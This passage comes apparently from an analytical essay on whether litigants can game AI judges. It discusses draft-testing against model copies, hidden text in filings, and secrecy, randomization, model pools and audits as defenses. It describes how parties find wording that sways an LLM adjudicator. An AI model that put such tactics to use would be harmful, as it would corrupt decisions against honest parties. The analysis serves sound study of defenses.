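Differences between human judges also give plaintiffs a reason to choose where they file. If the firm can send all 120 cases to the one susceptible judge, it gains the full $240,000 with human judges too. Something like this happened with patents. Albright had 23% of the national caseload, while an equal share for each federal district judge would have been less than 0.2%. When plaintiffs can choose, the most favorable judge in the country matters more than the average one. If one AI decided every case in the same way, a plaintiff would gain nothing by filing in a different town.

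### How quickly a discovery spreads

Litigants can react quickly to a human judge when the relevant facts are public. Goodwin reports that the Western District's share of American patent cases rose from 3% in 2018 to 24% in 2021. New unrelated filings dropped as soon as the random assignment order took effect. Less public knowledge tends to spread more slowly. For instance, the federal prosecutors whose cases clustered at drug thresholds seem to have learned the habit from colleagues.

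A trick for an AI judge could spread faster than one for a human judge because the people using it wouldn't need to understand it. A company that found a phrase or layout that raised its success rate could add it to a drafting tool, and thousands of litigants might file documents containing it within days. But the company might prefer to keep it secret, since wide use would alert the operator and let opponents copy it. A trick that one insurer used quietly in 5,000 claims could keep working longer than one that everybody knew.

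### Whether the judge notices and remembers

Judges can become suspicious, as Judge Spader did when Matthew Elliott hid text in his filings. A judge who catches a lawyer misquoting a document can check that lawyer's next brief more carefully and warn colleagues.

An LLM normally starts each case with no memory of previous ones. It may detect a suspicious passage, but it won't recognize a lawyer who tried something similar last month unless the operator supplies that information.

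The operator, however, can keep every filing and search them together. If 300 claims from unconnected parties contain the same unusual sentence, a search could find it in minutes, while twelve judges who each saw 25 of the claims might never notice. The operator would still have to decide whether the sentence was a trick or a useful template.

Human memory also has drawbacks. A judge who has come to distrust a lawyer may be unfair to that lawyer's next client. Judges may also fail to notice what influences them, as the sympathy result suggests. Noticing a pattern doesn't help if the judge welcomes it, and Albright knew why plaintiffs were coming to Waco and welcomed it.

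### Finding and repairing a weakness

A machine's greatest advantage over a human judge is that it is easier to test and correct. Its operator can run the same case thousands of times, changing one detail each time, to see which changes affect the decision. Nobody can do this with a human judge, who would remember the case and tire of it. Once the operator finds a correction that works, they can apply it to every pending case at once and rerun old cases to find out who lost because of the weakness.

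The response to Waco was much slower. Albright arrived in September 2018, and two senators complained to the Chief Justice in November 2021. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas ordered random assignment the following July and renewed it in December 2022. Its *Order re Patent Cases* (2024) also required anyone seeking to combine patent cases to file a motion giving "sufficient legal and factual justification". Each federal district makes its own assignment rules, so none of this bound other courts. In March 2024, the federal judiciary's policymaking body urged districts to avoid predictable assignments, but the Northern District of Texas declined to change anything.

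Suppose one trick works on one of twelve judges who share a caseload equally, and another works equally well on an AI that decides the whole caseload. The trick that works on the AI causes twelve times as many wrong decisions each month. If the human weakness lasts 46 months, as long as Albright's guaranteed patent docket in Waco did, the AI does less damage only if its operator fixes the problem within about four months. If litigants can steer every case to the susceptible judge, the operator has the full 46 months.

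An operator would be that quick only if it knew there was a problem. Gamed filings can look ordinary, and the party that benefits will not report them. A correction can also fail, or create a new weakness in every case at once, whereas a judge who compensates wrongly for a bias affects only their own cases. Litigants who have a copy of the machine can, like the operator, test it thousands of times, and they need to find only one weakness that the operator missed.

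### What a fair comparison would need

Some of these differences favor AI judges and others favor human judges, and their sizes are mostly unknown, so we can't tell from a list of them which kind of judge loses more accuracy. That requires measuring the accuracy of both after parties have adapted to each.

One test would give equally skilled advocates the same time and money to win disputes with known right answers, some before human judges and some before an AI. Advocates facing the AI could practice on a copy if real litigants would have one. The others could study the judges' past opinions and rehearse before stand-ins. Advocates for the deserving side would prepare as well, because adaptation can also correct errors. The test would need several rounds, so that judges could learn from experience and the AI's operator could fix the flaws it found. If real litigants could choose their judge,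 some of the advocates should have that choice too.

None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison. Posner and Saran tested both human and LLM judges, but without parties adapting to them, and Suttle and Lillis tested only LLMs. Ganglmair and colleagues measured how patent owners responded to a real judge, and Anderson and Heaton measured what lawyers achieved in real courts, but neither team could tell which decisions were correct.

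## Whether keeping the model secret helps

An operator worried about gaming can try keeping the model, its instructions or its decision rule secret from the parties. Governments already keep similar rules secret elsewhere, such as the formula the US tax authority uses to score returns for audit. Secrecy is harder to defend in a court, which normally has to tell the losing party why it lost.

### What an operator can hide

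An operator can hide some parts of an automated adjudicator while disclosing others:

| What the operator hides | What a party could do with it | What hiding it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's identity | Run the same model privately | Parties can't raise that model's known weaknesses |
| The instructions | Build a closer copy, and learn which facts matter | Parties can't object to an instruction that misstates the law |
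| The weights | Run and test the model without limit | Outside experts can't examine the model fully |
| The reasons for a decision | Learn which points won or lost | The loser can't tell whether there are grounds to appeal |
| Past decisions | Look for patterns in winning filings | Outsiders can't check whether similar cases end alike |

Hiding one detail about the model may achieve little if another is public. If a court uses a model whose weights anyone can download, naming the model also reveals its weights. Even hiding the name offers limited protection, since a party can practice on a different model. In the experiment on Swiss law exams, instructions tuned for one AI grader also raised scores with the other. An operator that sells a simulator of its own system loses most of the benefit of secrecy.

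The argument for secrecy is that uncertainty makes gaming less attractive. In the document-counting example, winning was worth 2 to a party. If one fake document costs 1, a party that knows it needs one more will add it, but a party won't if it thinks the chance that it will help is below 50%. But rewording a claim with a chatbot might cost only 0.02, so a chance of just over 1% is enough to justify it. Secrecy therefore discourages forgery and other costly changes much more than it discourages rewording, which is the easiest way to adapt to an LLM.

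### Colombia's poverty score

*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) provides strong evidence that revealing a formula can ruin it. From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households about their housing, utilities, schooling, family and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for benefits, mainly subsidized health insurance. The data cover about 18 million people.

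Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. Camacho and Conover found no statistically significant gap before 1998.

The evidence rules out several innocent explanations for the cluster of scores. The formula does not produce it, because the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers give a smooth spread of scores around 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not determine anyone's benefits, also showed no jump there. Municipalities did not appear to be interviewing in poorer neighborhoods than before.

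The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever changed the scores usually did it by changing the answers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these people, 97% scored below the cutoff and 91% had been interviewed after 1997. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, which suggests that local politicians were trading benefits for votes.

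Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. That is roughly a third of the number who should have qualified, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

The officials who learned the formula also controlled the data, so they could easily act on it. Litigants have similar control over their own filings, but the officials had an exact formula and a single number to aim for. For an LLM, the closest equivalent would be releasing the weights or a faithful simulator.

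The timing also doesn't prove that the formula alone caused the cluster. Many Colombians had at first believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and around the same time they were learning that they also needed a low score. Officials therefore had more reason to lower scores, and knowing the formula made it easier to do.

Secrecy did not prevent strategic behavior before 1998. Officials who didn't know the formula held more interviews before elections, especially in 1997. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret, but Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating that system too. They don't compare the scale of manipulation under the two systems, so secrecy may still have reduced it.

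### The price of opacity

Hiding a rule can also cause errors, because parties will guess at it and the operator can't foresee their guesses. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study an operator that has designed its rule to withstand gaming but keeps it secret. Parties estimate the rule from other people's results and adapt to their estimate. If f is the real rule and f̂ is the parties' estimate, then

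price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where the first term is the operator's error rate when parties respond to their estimate, and the second is its error rate when they respond to the real rule. A positive price means that the operator would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

Under the document-counting rule, a small misunderstanding can be expensive. As before, a valid claim has at least five genuine documents, each fake costs 0.5, and the operator demands eight documents to allow for padding. Suppose the operator hides this number and parties guess seven.

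| Genuine documents | Claims | Result if the bar of eight is public | Result if parties guess seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 400 | Rightly refused | Rightly refused |
| 4 | 100 | Rightly refused | Add three, rightly refused |
| 5 | 200 | Add three, rightly granted | Add two, wrongly refused |
| 6 | 180 | Add two, rightly granted | Add one, wrongly refused |
| 7 | 20 | Add one, rightly granted | Add none, wrongly refused |
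| 8 or more | 100 | Rightly granted | Rightly granted |

The operator makes no errors when the bar is public but wrongly refuses 400 of 1,000 claims when it is secret, so the price of opacity is 40 percentage points. Yet the guess was nearly right, since bars of seven and eight give different results for only 20 claims when applied to the original, unpadded files. Secrecy causes many more errors than that because parties with five or six documents pad their files to exactly seven, where the two bars give different results.

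If the operator knew that parties would keep aiming for seven, it could lower the bar to seven and make only 100 errors, all on claims with four genuine documents. But it chose eight on the assumption that parties would know the bar, and once it hid the rule from them, it could no longer predict what they would file.

Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also reduce errors. Suppose a less careful operator demands only five documents. If this is public, parties with two, three or four genuine documents add fakes and win. If it is secret and everyone guesses eight, a party with four believes it needs four fakes. These would cost 2 in total, and winning is worth no more than that, so it adds none. Parties with fewer genuine documents would expect to need even more fakes, so they add none either, and every decision is correct. Secrecy helps here only because the parties guess too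 high.

This limits what the theory implies for AI judges. An AI judge tested only on old case files is more like the five-document rule than the eight-document one, because nobody has designed it to withstand gaming. Secrecy might protect such a system for a while, but developers gain less from it, and lose more, as they make their systems more resistant to gaming.

The theory also leaves out any opposing party who could expose a padded file, and its measure of error doesn't count the burden on deserving claimants who have to pad theirs. Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could greatly increase error in experiments on simulated data and on a large set of loan requests, but they did not study legal disputes.

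### Secrecy when the rule keeps changing

An operator might hope to keep parties from adapting to its system by updating it without telling them. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines an operator that decides cases one at a time, learns the right answer after each, and can then revise its rule. Parties can't see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones and respond to a weighted average of them. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, where γ is between 0 and 1, so a higher γ gives older rules more weight.

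Shao and her co-authors find that a learning operator's worst-case number of mistakes can be higher with a hidden rule than with a public one, by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ) or k, depending on the circumstances. Here k is the largest number of different original files that parties could alter to look the same. If γ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

The first factor arises because parties keep responding to rules the operator has already abandoned. The second arises because the operator loses information. A party that can see that it can't satisfy the current rule will leave its file alone, so the operator sees the original. A party with an outdated idea of the rule may alter its file pointlessly. The operator then can't tell which of the k possible originals the party started with, so it is harder to learn from the mistake.

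The result concerns the worst possible sequence of cases and an operator that never chooses its rule at random, so it does not necessarily follow that a secretive tribunal would make ten or twenty times as many errors in practice. It also assumes that some rule would decide every case correctly even if parties knew it. The assumption that fits litigation least is that the operator learns the right answer after every case, since courts seldom do. Parties to a real dispute would also know, at best, past decisions and not the exact rules behind them.

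Even so, the result gives operators a reason to announce when they change models. Otherwise, lawyers may keep writing for the old model, and honest clients will pay for advice that no longer helps them.

### When disclosure makes gaming possible

Officials often assert that people will game any system whose workings they know. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that this is true in far fewer situations than the officials suggest. Most automated decisions rely on proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what the decision-maker really cares about. Disclosure causes harmful gaming only if four conditions hold, which they restate in their later work:

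1. The proxy is loose enough that a person can score well on it without deserving to.
2. The disclosed information concerns something that people can change.
3. The change is worth its cost.
4. The change improves the person's score without making them more deserving or correcting an error.

If any of these fails, the operator can disclose the information safely. A short job applicant who learns that the employer prefers tall people can't become taller, but can dispute the preference. Canadian banks disclose the measures they use to assess mortgage applicants, such as income and liquid assets, and Cofone and Strandburg see no sign that applicants game them. An operator can also usually disclose what its system is meant to predict, where its data come from, and which features it uses, while withholding how much weight each feature gets.

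Cofone and Strandburg's argument fits litigation less well because they expect people to have little chance of falsifying the data, which somebody else usually collects. In a documents-only arbitration, the parties write or select almost everything the system processes. Cofone and Strandburg recognize that people can easily falsify information they supply themselves, as on a résumé, and suggest relying on third parties or verified sources. An operator could thus safely announce that its system gives great weight to bank records or to the opponent's own emails, but announcing that it favors numbered findings would be riskier.

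Cofone and Strandburg also expect complexity to protect machine learning systems from gaming, because a person would have to understand how the many features interact and change several at once. But a party with a simulator or a private copy can find a winning version of its submission by trial and error. They acknowledge that one weakness in an automated system can affect many cases, and that an unmodified model will keep responding the same way to a trick that a judge might come to suspect.

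### Gaming as an excuse for secrecy

An operator may also exaggerate the danger of gaming to avoid scrutiny. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) discusses this problem. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has different interests and can hide what they do. The public wants accurate and fair decisions, while an operator may want to save money, avoid blame or protect its reputation. Secrecy makes it harder for the public to tell whether the operator has done careful work.

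Cofone and Strandburg give the example of New York City's school admissions system, which uses priority rules and random numbers to match students with schools. Officials have cited trade secrecy and a broad concern about gaming to justify keeping parts of the process from families. Such claims may be sincere, but Cofone and Strandburg think the people making them should have to support them.

They propose using error rates to test the claim that secrecy is needed, because an operator can publish these without helping anyone game the system. If a system grants many undeserving claims but refuses few deserving ones, an operator that insists on secrecy to keep out undeserving claimants is worrying about an error it has otherwise tolerated. The argument for secrecy is more believable when the system already grants few undeserving claims. If error rates differ greatly between social groups, the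 operator should disclose more unless it can justify the differences.

Cofone and Strandburg also argue that disclosure usually poses little risk to accurate systems. A charity that wants committed staff might look for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years. Few uncommitted people would do that to get a job, which is also why the measure is accurate. A single ten-hour stint would be easy to fake and would be a poor measure even before disclosure.

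They allow for an exception when a sign is accurate but easy to defeat, because its connection to what it indicates is incidental and under the control of the people being judged. If only gang members use a certain hideout, being seen there is an excellent sign of membership, but it becomes useless when the gang learns that the police are watching and moves elsewhere.

This exception could matter more than the rule for an AI judge. High accuracy on old files may depend on an equally incidental sign, such as a writing style that careful parties happened to use. The operator's error rates on those files are therefore weak evidence that disclosure is safe.

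Cofone and Strandburg's argument about moderately accurate systems has a related weakness. They see no general reason to expect disclosure to cause more gaming than error correction if a system makes both kinds of error about equally often. But an accurate system makes far more correct refusals, which gaming could overturn, than wrong ones, which disclosure could help correct (nine times as many in the earlier example of 1,000 claims). Fear of gaming can therefore be reasonable even when the two kinds of error are about equally common.

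The two authors accept that keeping a gameable rule secret may sometimes be the best available option, if a sufficiently accurate alternative would be too difficult or expensive to build. But they object to letting the operator decide this alone.

### Telling different people different things

An operator can disclose different information to different groups. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish the people a system decides about, the wider public, and commercial competitors, who can each use different information, for good or ill. The public needs to know how often the system is wrong, and the parties need enough information to prepare a case and contest the result. Details that would help someone game the system can go to an oversight body instead. However, a member of the public may also be a future litigant, so information given to one group can reach another.

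Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a technical way to do this for public research grants. Applicants would not see the model or the scoring guide, but an independent auditor could check that the agency had used the ones it declared. The evaluation would work as follows:

1. The agency records a hash of the application. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change it.
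2. Software removes hidden text, logs anything suspicious, and records a second hash of the cleaned version.
3. The model scores the cleaned version inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't inspect.
4. The hardware signs a record that links both hashes, the versions of the model and scoring guide, and the result.
5. If an applicant appeals, the auditor checks this record against the approved versions.

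This would protect applicants against some misconduct that secrecy could otherwise hide. For instance, an official could not change a score or use a different scoring guide for a disfavored applicant without leaving evidence. In arbitration, it could show a losing party that the same version of the system had handled both sides' earlier cases.

But the record would not show that the decision was right. Bicakci states that it proves which model ran, and that judging whether the model is fair requires separate audits. The design also does not stop applicants from learning what the model rewards by other means, such as studying successful applications. It helps the agency keep the model secret, so it can reduce gaming only as much as secrecy does.

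The proposal also suits grants better than lawsuits. A rejected grant applicant may accept an auditor's word that the agency followed its procedure, but a litigant is normally entitled to argue that the procedure itself was wrong. An auditor who checks the system in private can't make that argument for them.

### Secrecy and fair procedure

Three duties of courts limit what an operator can keep secret about the model. Courts give reasons so that the losing party can understand the result and appeal, and so that the public can hold judges to account. They publish judgments partly so that people can see whether judges treat similar cases alike. They also let parties respond to the material used against them.

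The best-known American case on secret algorithms is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. When sentencing Eric Loomis, the judge had referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The developer considered the program's weighting of its inputs a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had produced it.

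The court rejected this argument. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the score, and the score was only one of the factors behind the sentence. But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS, and it required reports containing the scores to warn judges about the program's limits, including that its weighting is secret.

This reasoning would give much less support to a secret AI judge. A risk score is one piece of information for a judge who decides independently, but an automated adjudicator may write the whole decision, and a reviewer may sign it with few changes. Litigants would also gain little from being able to check the inputs, many of which they wrote. They would want to know how the system used those inputs.

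European law requires more explanation, at least for some automated decisions. In case C-203/22, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

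The last part of the ruling makes disclosure depend on the audience. But an explanation of what would have changed the result is also what someone trying to game the system wants. The risk is small when the explanation is "a higher income", which is hard to fake in a verified record. It would be greater if an AI judge truthfully told a contractor that the claim would have succeeded with its second and third paragraphs reversed.

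Ordinary legal reasons are less dangerous to disclose than the model itself. If a decision explains that an unsigned change order failed because no email confirmed it, the next contractor will look for a confirming email or make sure to get one, and both are improvements. An LLM's stated reasons are much less likely to reveal that the order of paragraphs in a submission affected the decision, so parties find such weaknesses mainly by testing the system. Hiding the reasons would therefore harm honest parties while doing little to stop the most worrying kind of gaming.

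The same distinction applies to instructions. An instruction to treat unsigned change orders as unauthorized works like a rule of law, and parties should be able to argue that it is wrong. An instruction to send files containing certain suspicious phrases for closer human review is more like the tax authority's audit formula. It determines who gets reviewed, and the party can still contest whatever follows. An operator has a much better case for keeping the second instruction secret, as long as the review is fair and the phrases don't count against the party in the decision.

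### Who works out a secret rule

Keeping a model secret rarely keeps everyone equally ignorant of how it works. Germany's main credit-scoring agency, SCHUFA, does not publish its formula, so campaigners tried to reconstruct it from credit data they asked people to donate. An insurer with 5,000 decided claims can attempt something similar using its own records.

Suppose again that the secret bar is eight documents and each fake costs 0.5. The insurer's records show that claims with eight documents succeed and claims with seven fail. A subcontractor knows of only three claims, two that failed with five and seven documents and one that succeeded with ten, so she can tell only that the bar is eight, nine or ten. If she has five genuine documents, reaching eight would cost her 1.5. If she thinks the three possibilities are equally likely, eight documents give her a one-in-three chance of winning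 2. That chance is worth about 0.67, less than the fakes would cost, so she doesn't buy them. She loses a valid claim that a company with the same evidence and the insurer's records would have won.

Ghalme and colleagues found a similar inequality in their experiments with loan data, where people learned about the secret rule from their contacts. Secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections. The experiments did not involve litigation, but a person with one lawsuit in a lifetime is much like someone with few contacts, while an insurer has the equivalent of thousands.

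Publishing decisions narrows this gap because it gives everyone the evidence that repeat players already have. It may also help some parties to game the system. If the insurer's own tests had already revealed the weakness, it would lose little from publication, and the subcontractor or an independent researcher could find the weakness too.

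## Whether randomizing decisions helps

Secrecy works only while parties don't know how an automated adjudicator decides. Randomization, which lets chance affect which model or rule decides a case or the decision itself, can work even if they know everything except how the draw will come out. An operator could use chance in four ways:

- draw one model from a pool for each case
- add noise near the decision threshold, so that close claims win only some of the time
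- pick a random sample of cases for a close audit
- leave an LLM's own variability in place, since a model may answer the same question differently on different runs

### How chance weakens gaming

In the earlier example, testing ten drafts on a faithful copy of the judge raised a party's chance of winning from 30% to 97%, but only because the real judge gave the same text the same verdict. If the judge instead gives every submission an independent 30% chance of winning, testing drafts doesn't help, but neither does good evidence, because the judge ignores the text.

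An operator could also replace only some of a system's verdicts with coin tosses. Suppose that the system decides 90% of honest files correctly and that, as in the earlier examples, winning is worth 2 to a party.

| Verdicts replaced by a coin toss | Accuracy on honest files | Turning a loss into a win pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2 |
| 25% | 80% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 70% | 1 |
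| 99% | 50% | 0.02 |

The operator has to give up 20 points of accuracy to deter a forgery that costs 1. To deter a rewording that costs only 0.02, the operator would have to decide almost every case by coin toss. Randomizing reduces gaming only by weakening the link between the file and the outcome, which honest parties also depend on.

### Noise near the threshold

The operator can do better by randomizing only where parties are tempted to cheat. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example where this makes decisions more accurate. Half the applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1, and an unqualified applicant loses 0.5 by passing for a qualified one. A fixed rule that accepts everyone who looks qualified is right only half the time, because everyone will then look qualified, as is a rule that accepts or rejects everyone.

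Now suppose the decision-maker accepts everyone who looks qualified and a random half of those who don't. Faking raises an applicant's chance from 50% to 100%, which is worth 0.5, no more than it costs. Nobody fakes, so the decision-maker accepts all the qualified applicants and rejects half the unqualified ones. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

If faking costs c instead of 0.5, the same method gives an accuracy of (1 + c) ÷ 2. Rewording that costs 0.02 when winning is worth 2 gives c = 0.01 and an accuracy of 50.5%. Noise near the threshold therefore does little against the low-cost changes that matter most with an LLM.

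The decision-maker in the example also can't set a higher bar. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, applicants have scores from 1 to 100, those with at least 50 are qualified, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A fixed bar of 52 then decides every case correctly, because only applicants with at least 50 can profitably reach it. Randomizing becomes useful when the bar can't be raised. For instance, a contractor either has a signed change order or doesn't, so an operator who already requires one can't make that requirement stricter.

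Braverman and Garg also look for the most efficient rule, defining efficiency as accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of adapting. They prove that, under mild assumptions about costs, there is always a most efficient rule that gives nobody a reason to adapt. Under this rule, no change raises a person's chance of winning by more than the change costs.

In the document-counting example, where each fake costs 0.5, the chance of winning could rise by 25 percentage points per document, from 25% with four documents (one too few for a valid claim) to 100% with seven. Applied to the 1,000 claims in the earlier example on opacity, this lottery would wrongly grant about 25 of the 100 claims with four documents and wrongly refuse about 145 of the 380 with five or six. A published threshold of eight documents led to no errors, but deserving claimants spent as much on padding as 245 wins are worth.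 The lottery is more efficient by this measure, but few courts would accept 170 wrong decisions to save claimants that expense.

The operator would also be tempted to abandon the lottery, because once nobody fakes anything, it could decide more cases correctly by applying the true standard to the files. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation arises with every randomized rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one. If parties expect the operator to give in, they will go back to faking. Software can follow published probabilities without fail, but a human arbitrator who reviewed its drafts would naturally correct an award to someone with too little evidence.

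One way around this is to add noise to the evidence instead of the decision. If half of the unqualified applicants look qualified by luck, a fixed rule gets the same 75% accuracy without a lottery that anyone could abandon. Braverman and Garg show that noisy evidence can also make decisions fairer. In their example, two equally qualified groups differ in how easily they can game the rule, and the best single threshold is less accurate for the smaller group. With enough noise, neither group games the rule, and decisions are equally accurate for both. A court could add noise by considering only a random selection of exhibits, but it would have to explain to the losing party why it had ignored the others.

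### Whether to reveal the draw

An operator that randomizes its choice of rule must decide whether parties learn which rule was drawn before or after they file. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found a setting in which revealing the rule beforehand serves the decision-maker better. Cases arrive one at a time, in the worst possible sequence, and the operator learns the right answer after each. The paper compares a version in which parties know only the odds when they decide how to change their files with one in which the operator draws a rule and shows it to the party first.

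If a party could turn its file into any of 20 others, and the operator draws its decision rule at random but keeps the draw hidden, a bad enough sequence of cases makes the operator wrong about a quarter of the time, even though some fixed rule would have been wrong in at most 5% of those cases. This is true even of lotteries that give nobody a reason to game the system, like those Braverman and Garg recommend. If the operator reveals the draw, its error rate approaches that of the best fixed rule as cases accumulate.

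Revealing the randomly drawn rule helps the operator partly because a party who knows the rule responds to it predictably, whereas one who knows only the odds responds to a blend of all the possible rules. It also lets the operator learn from unaltered files. The operator occasionally uses a rule that grants every claim, and a party who sees that it will win anyway leaves its file alone. The operator can then work out how every other rule would have treated the original file. Randomizing still offers some protection when the draw is revealed, because whoever chooses the sequence of cases has to choose each one before the operator draws the rule.

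A court could easily announce which model it will use when a case opens, before either side writes its submission. But it could not grant random claims as an experiment, since a defendant would have to pay for each one, and it seldom learns who deserved to win. The learning method that Ahmadi and colleagues describe requires both random grants and knowledge of who deserved to win, so a court could not use it. The method also guarantees only that the court would eventually do about as well as its best single rule does when parties game it, and that rule may be poor.

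Naming the model before the parties file would also let a party test many drafts on it. A court worried about this should choose the model at random after they have filed.

### Drawing a model from a pool

Suppose an operator has five models and picks one at random after the parties have filed. Each model always gives the same verdict on the same text, and each draft has an independent 30% chance of winning before each model. A party with copies of all five models tests its drafts on each and files the draft that wins before the most models.

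| Drafts tested | Chance of winning before one known model | Chance of winning before a random one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 62% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 83% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 98% |

The pool makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it. Against five models, a party needs 5,000 runs to get about the same chance of winning as it would get from ten runs against a single model. That should deter a subcontractor with one claim, but it may not deter an insurer with thousands.

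All this assumes that the models have different weaknesses. If the same wording sways all five, a draft that wins before one model will also win before the others, and the right-hand column will match the middle one. Five versions of one company's model might offer little more protection than a single model.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to decide 500 legal questions based on federal appeals that had divided the judges. Any two of the models agreed 70–79% of the time, although each agreed with the actual court only 46–54% of the time. The models might agree with each other because their training was similar, in which case they may share weaknesses too. But the case summaries may also have accidentally favored one side, and then the agreement would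 not show whether the models share weaknesses.

Suttle and Lillis's persuasion experiment is more encouraging. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favor the side with fewer arguments and the Qwen models the side with more, so no number of arguments would suit both. In the Swiss law exams, however, instructions tuned for one grader also raised scores with the other. An operator would have to measure how well filings tuned for one of its models work on the others, because models of different brands may share weaknesses.

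Variety can also reduce accuracy. If the best model gets 90% of cases right and the other four get 85%, the pool averages 86%. An operator that adds a poor model because it is unusual gains some protection against gaming but makes more errors on files from honest litigants.

### How often LLMs change their answers

LLMs already supply some randomness by accident. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro 500 questions, repeating each one 20 times in identical words. They set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Claude still gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini to 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose temperature users can't lower, gave conflicting answers to 14 of the 50 questions it received.

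The developers don't publish enough detail to establish why the same model can give opposite answers to the same request. Possible causes include differences between servers and the order in which computers add long lists of rounded numbers, which can slightly change the result. A legal expert who compared opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. In a dispute over commercial speech, for example, some answers treated a restriction as broader than necessary and others did not.

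These figures overstate how random the models were. A question counted as unstable even if 19 of the 20 answers agreed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave nearly unanimous answers to many questions. The cases were also hard enough to split a panel of judges. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that each question required a model to weigh all the issues in a case, so the results may not apply to a narrower question, such as what one word in a contract means. The models also date from 2024, and a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time on the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used.

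Instability offers little protection from a party that can run its drafts many times. Suppose that one of its ten drafts wins on 70% of runs and the other nine win on 30%. A draft picked at random has a 34% chance of winning. If the party runs each draft once and files one that won, its chance rises to only about 39%, because most of the winning drafts are weaker ones that won by chance. If it runs each draft 20 times and files the one with the most wins, it will nearly always find the best draft, and its chance rises to about 69%. The instability has raised the number of runs needed from 10 to 200, which is still cheap on a public model. An honest party who never tested anything faces the same randomness in the verdict and gets no benefit from it.

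The operator could remove most of the instability by running each case 21 times and adopting the majority verdict. Identical files would then nearly always get the same result. But the party's best draft would win 97% of the time instead of 70%, so the party would gain more by finding it. A file that won 70% of runs because of its evidence would also rise to 97%, since majority voting amplifies the effect of anything that sways the system, whether or not it should affect the verdict.

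A human reviewer could also misuse the instability. An arbitrator who dislikes a draft award can rerun the system until it produces one they prefer, and the parties would not know because they see only the final award.

### Random audits

Cases can also be chosen at random for closer review, which is much easier to defend because no claim is decided by chance. Samaha (2009), in *Randomization in Adjudication*, describes the usual reason for random audits. An authority that can't check everyone can check a few and punish violations more severely. If auditors examine 5% of filings and catch every forgery in them, forging loses money on average once the fine is more than 19 times the gain.

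Random audits with penalties work against forged documents and hidden commands because these break rules. A party that tested a hundred drafts and filed the best has usually broken no rule, so auditors can't punish it and can only replace the verdict if they think it is wrong. If they audit 5% of cases, this reduces the expected gain from tuning a brief by at most 5%.

Audits may be more valuable for what the operator learns. If experienced people carefully decide 400 randomly chosen cases and find that the system got 20% of them wrong, its error rate on all current cases is probably between 16% and 24%. Unlike a historical comparison, this estimate comes from files written by parties who knew that a machine would decide. Its accuracy depends on the auditors' judgment, and a polished filing can mislead them too.

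Scholars have proposed similar lotteries for human institutions. In *The lottery docket*, Epps and Ortman want the US Supreme Court to review some randomly selected appeals court judgments, because it now picks its own cases and learns too little about how the law works in ordinary ones. Brennan-Marquez, Brown and Henderson (2024) argue that sending randomly chosen criminal cases to trial would reveal irregularities in how police investigate and prosecutors charge. Most criminal cases end in plea bargains, which hide such problems much as settlements can hide an AI judge's mistakes.

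### Random judges and random verdicts

Courts have punished judges for deciding by chance. Samaha describes a case in which a divorced father and the children's grandparents could not agree who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day. Judge Helen Brown of Michigan found their arguments equally strong and tossed a coin. The state's highest court censured her, though she also faced an unrelated charge. Virginia's highest court removed a judge who had tossed a coin in a custody dispute.

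Many courts assign cases to judges at random, as the Waco division did with patent cases after 2022. When judges differ widely in how they rule, random assignment can in effect randomize the outcome. Samaha cites a study of immigration judges in New York City whose rates of granting asylum ranged from 5% to 90%.

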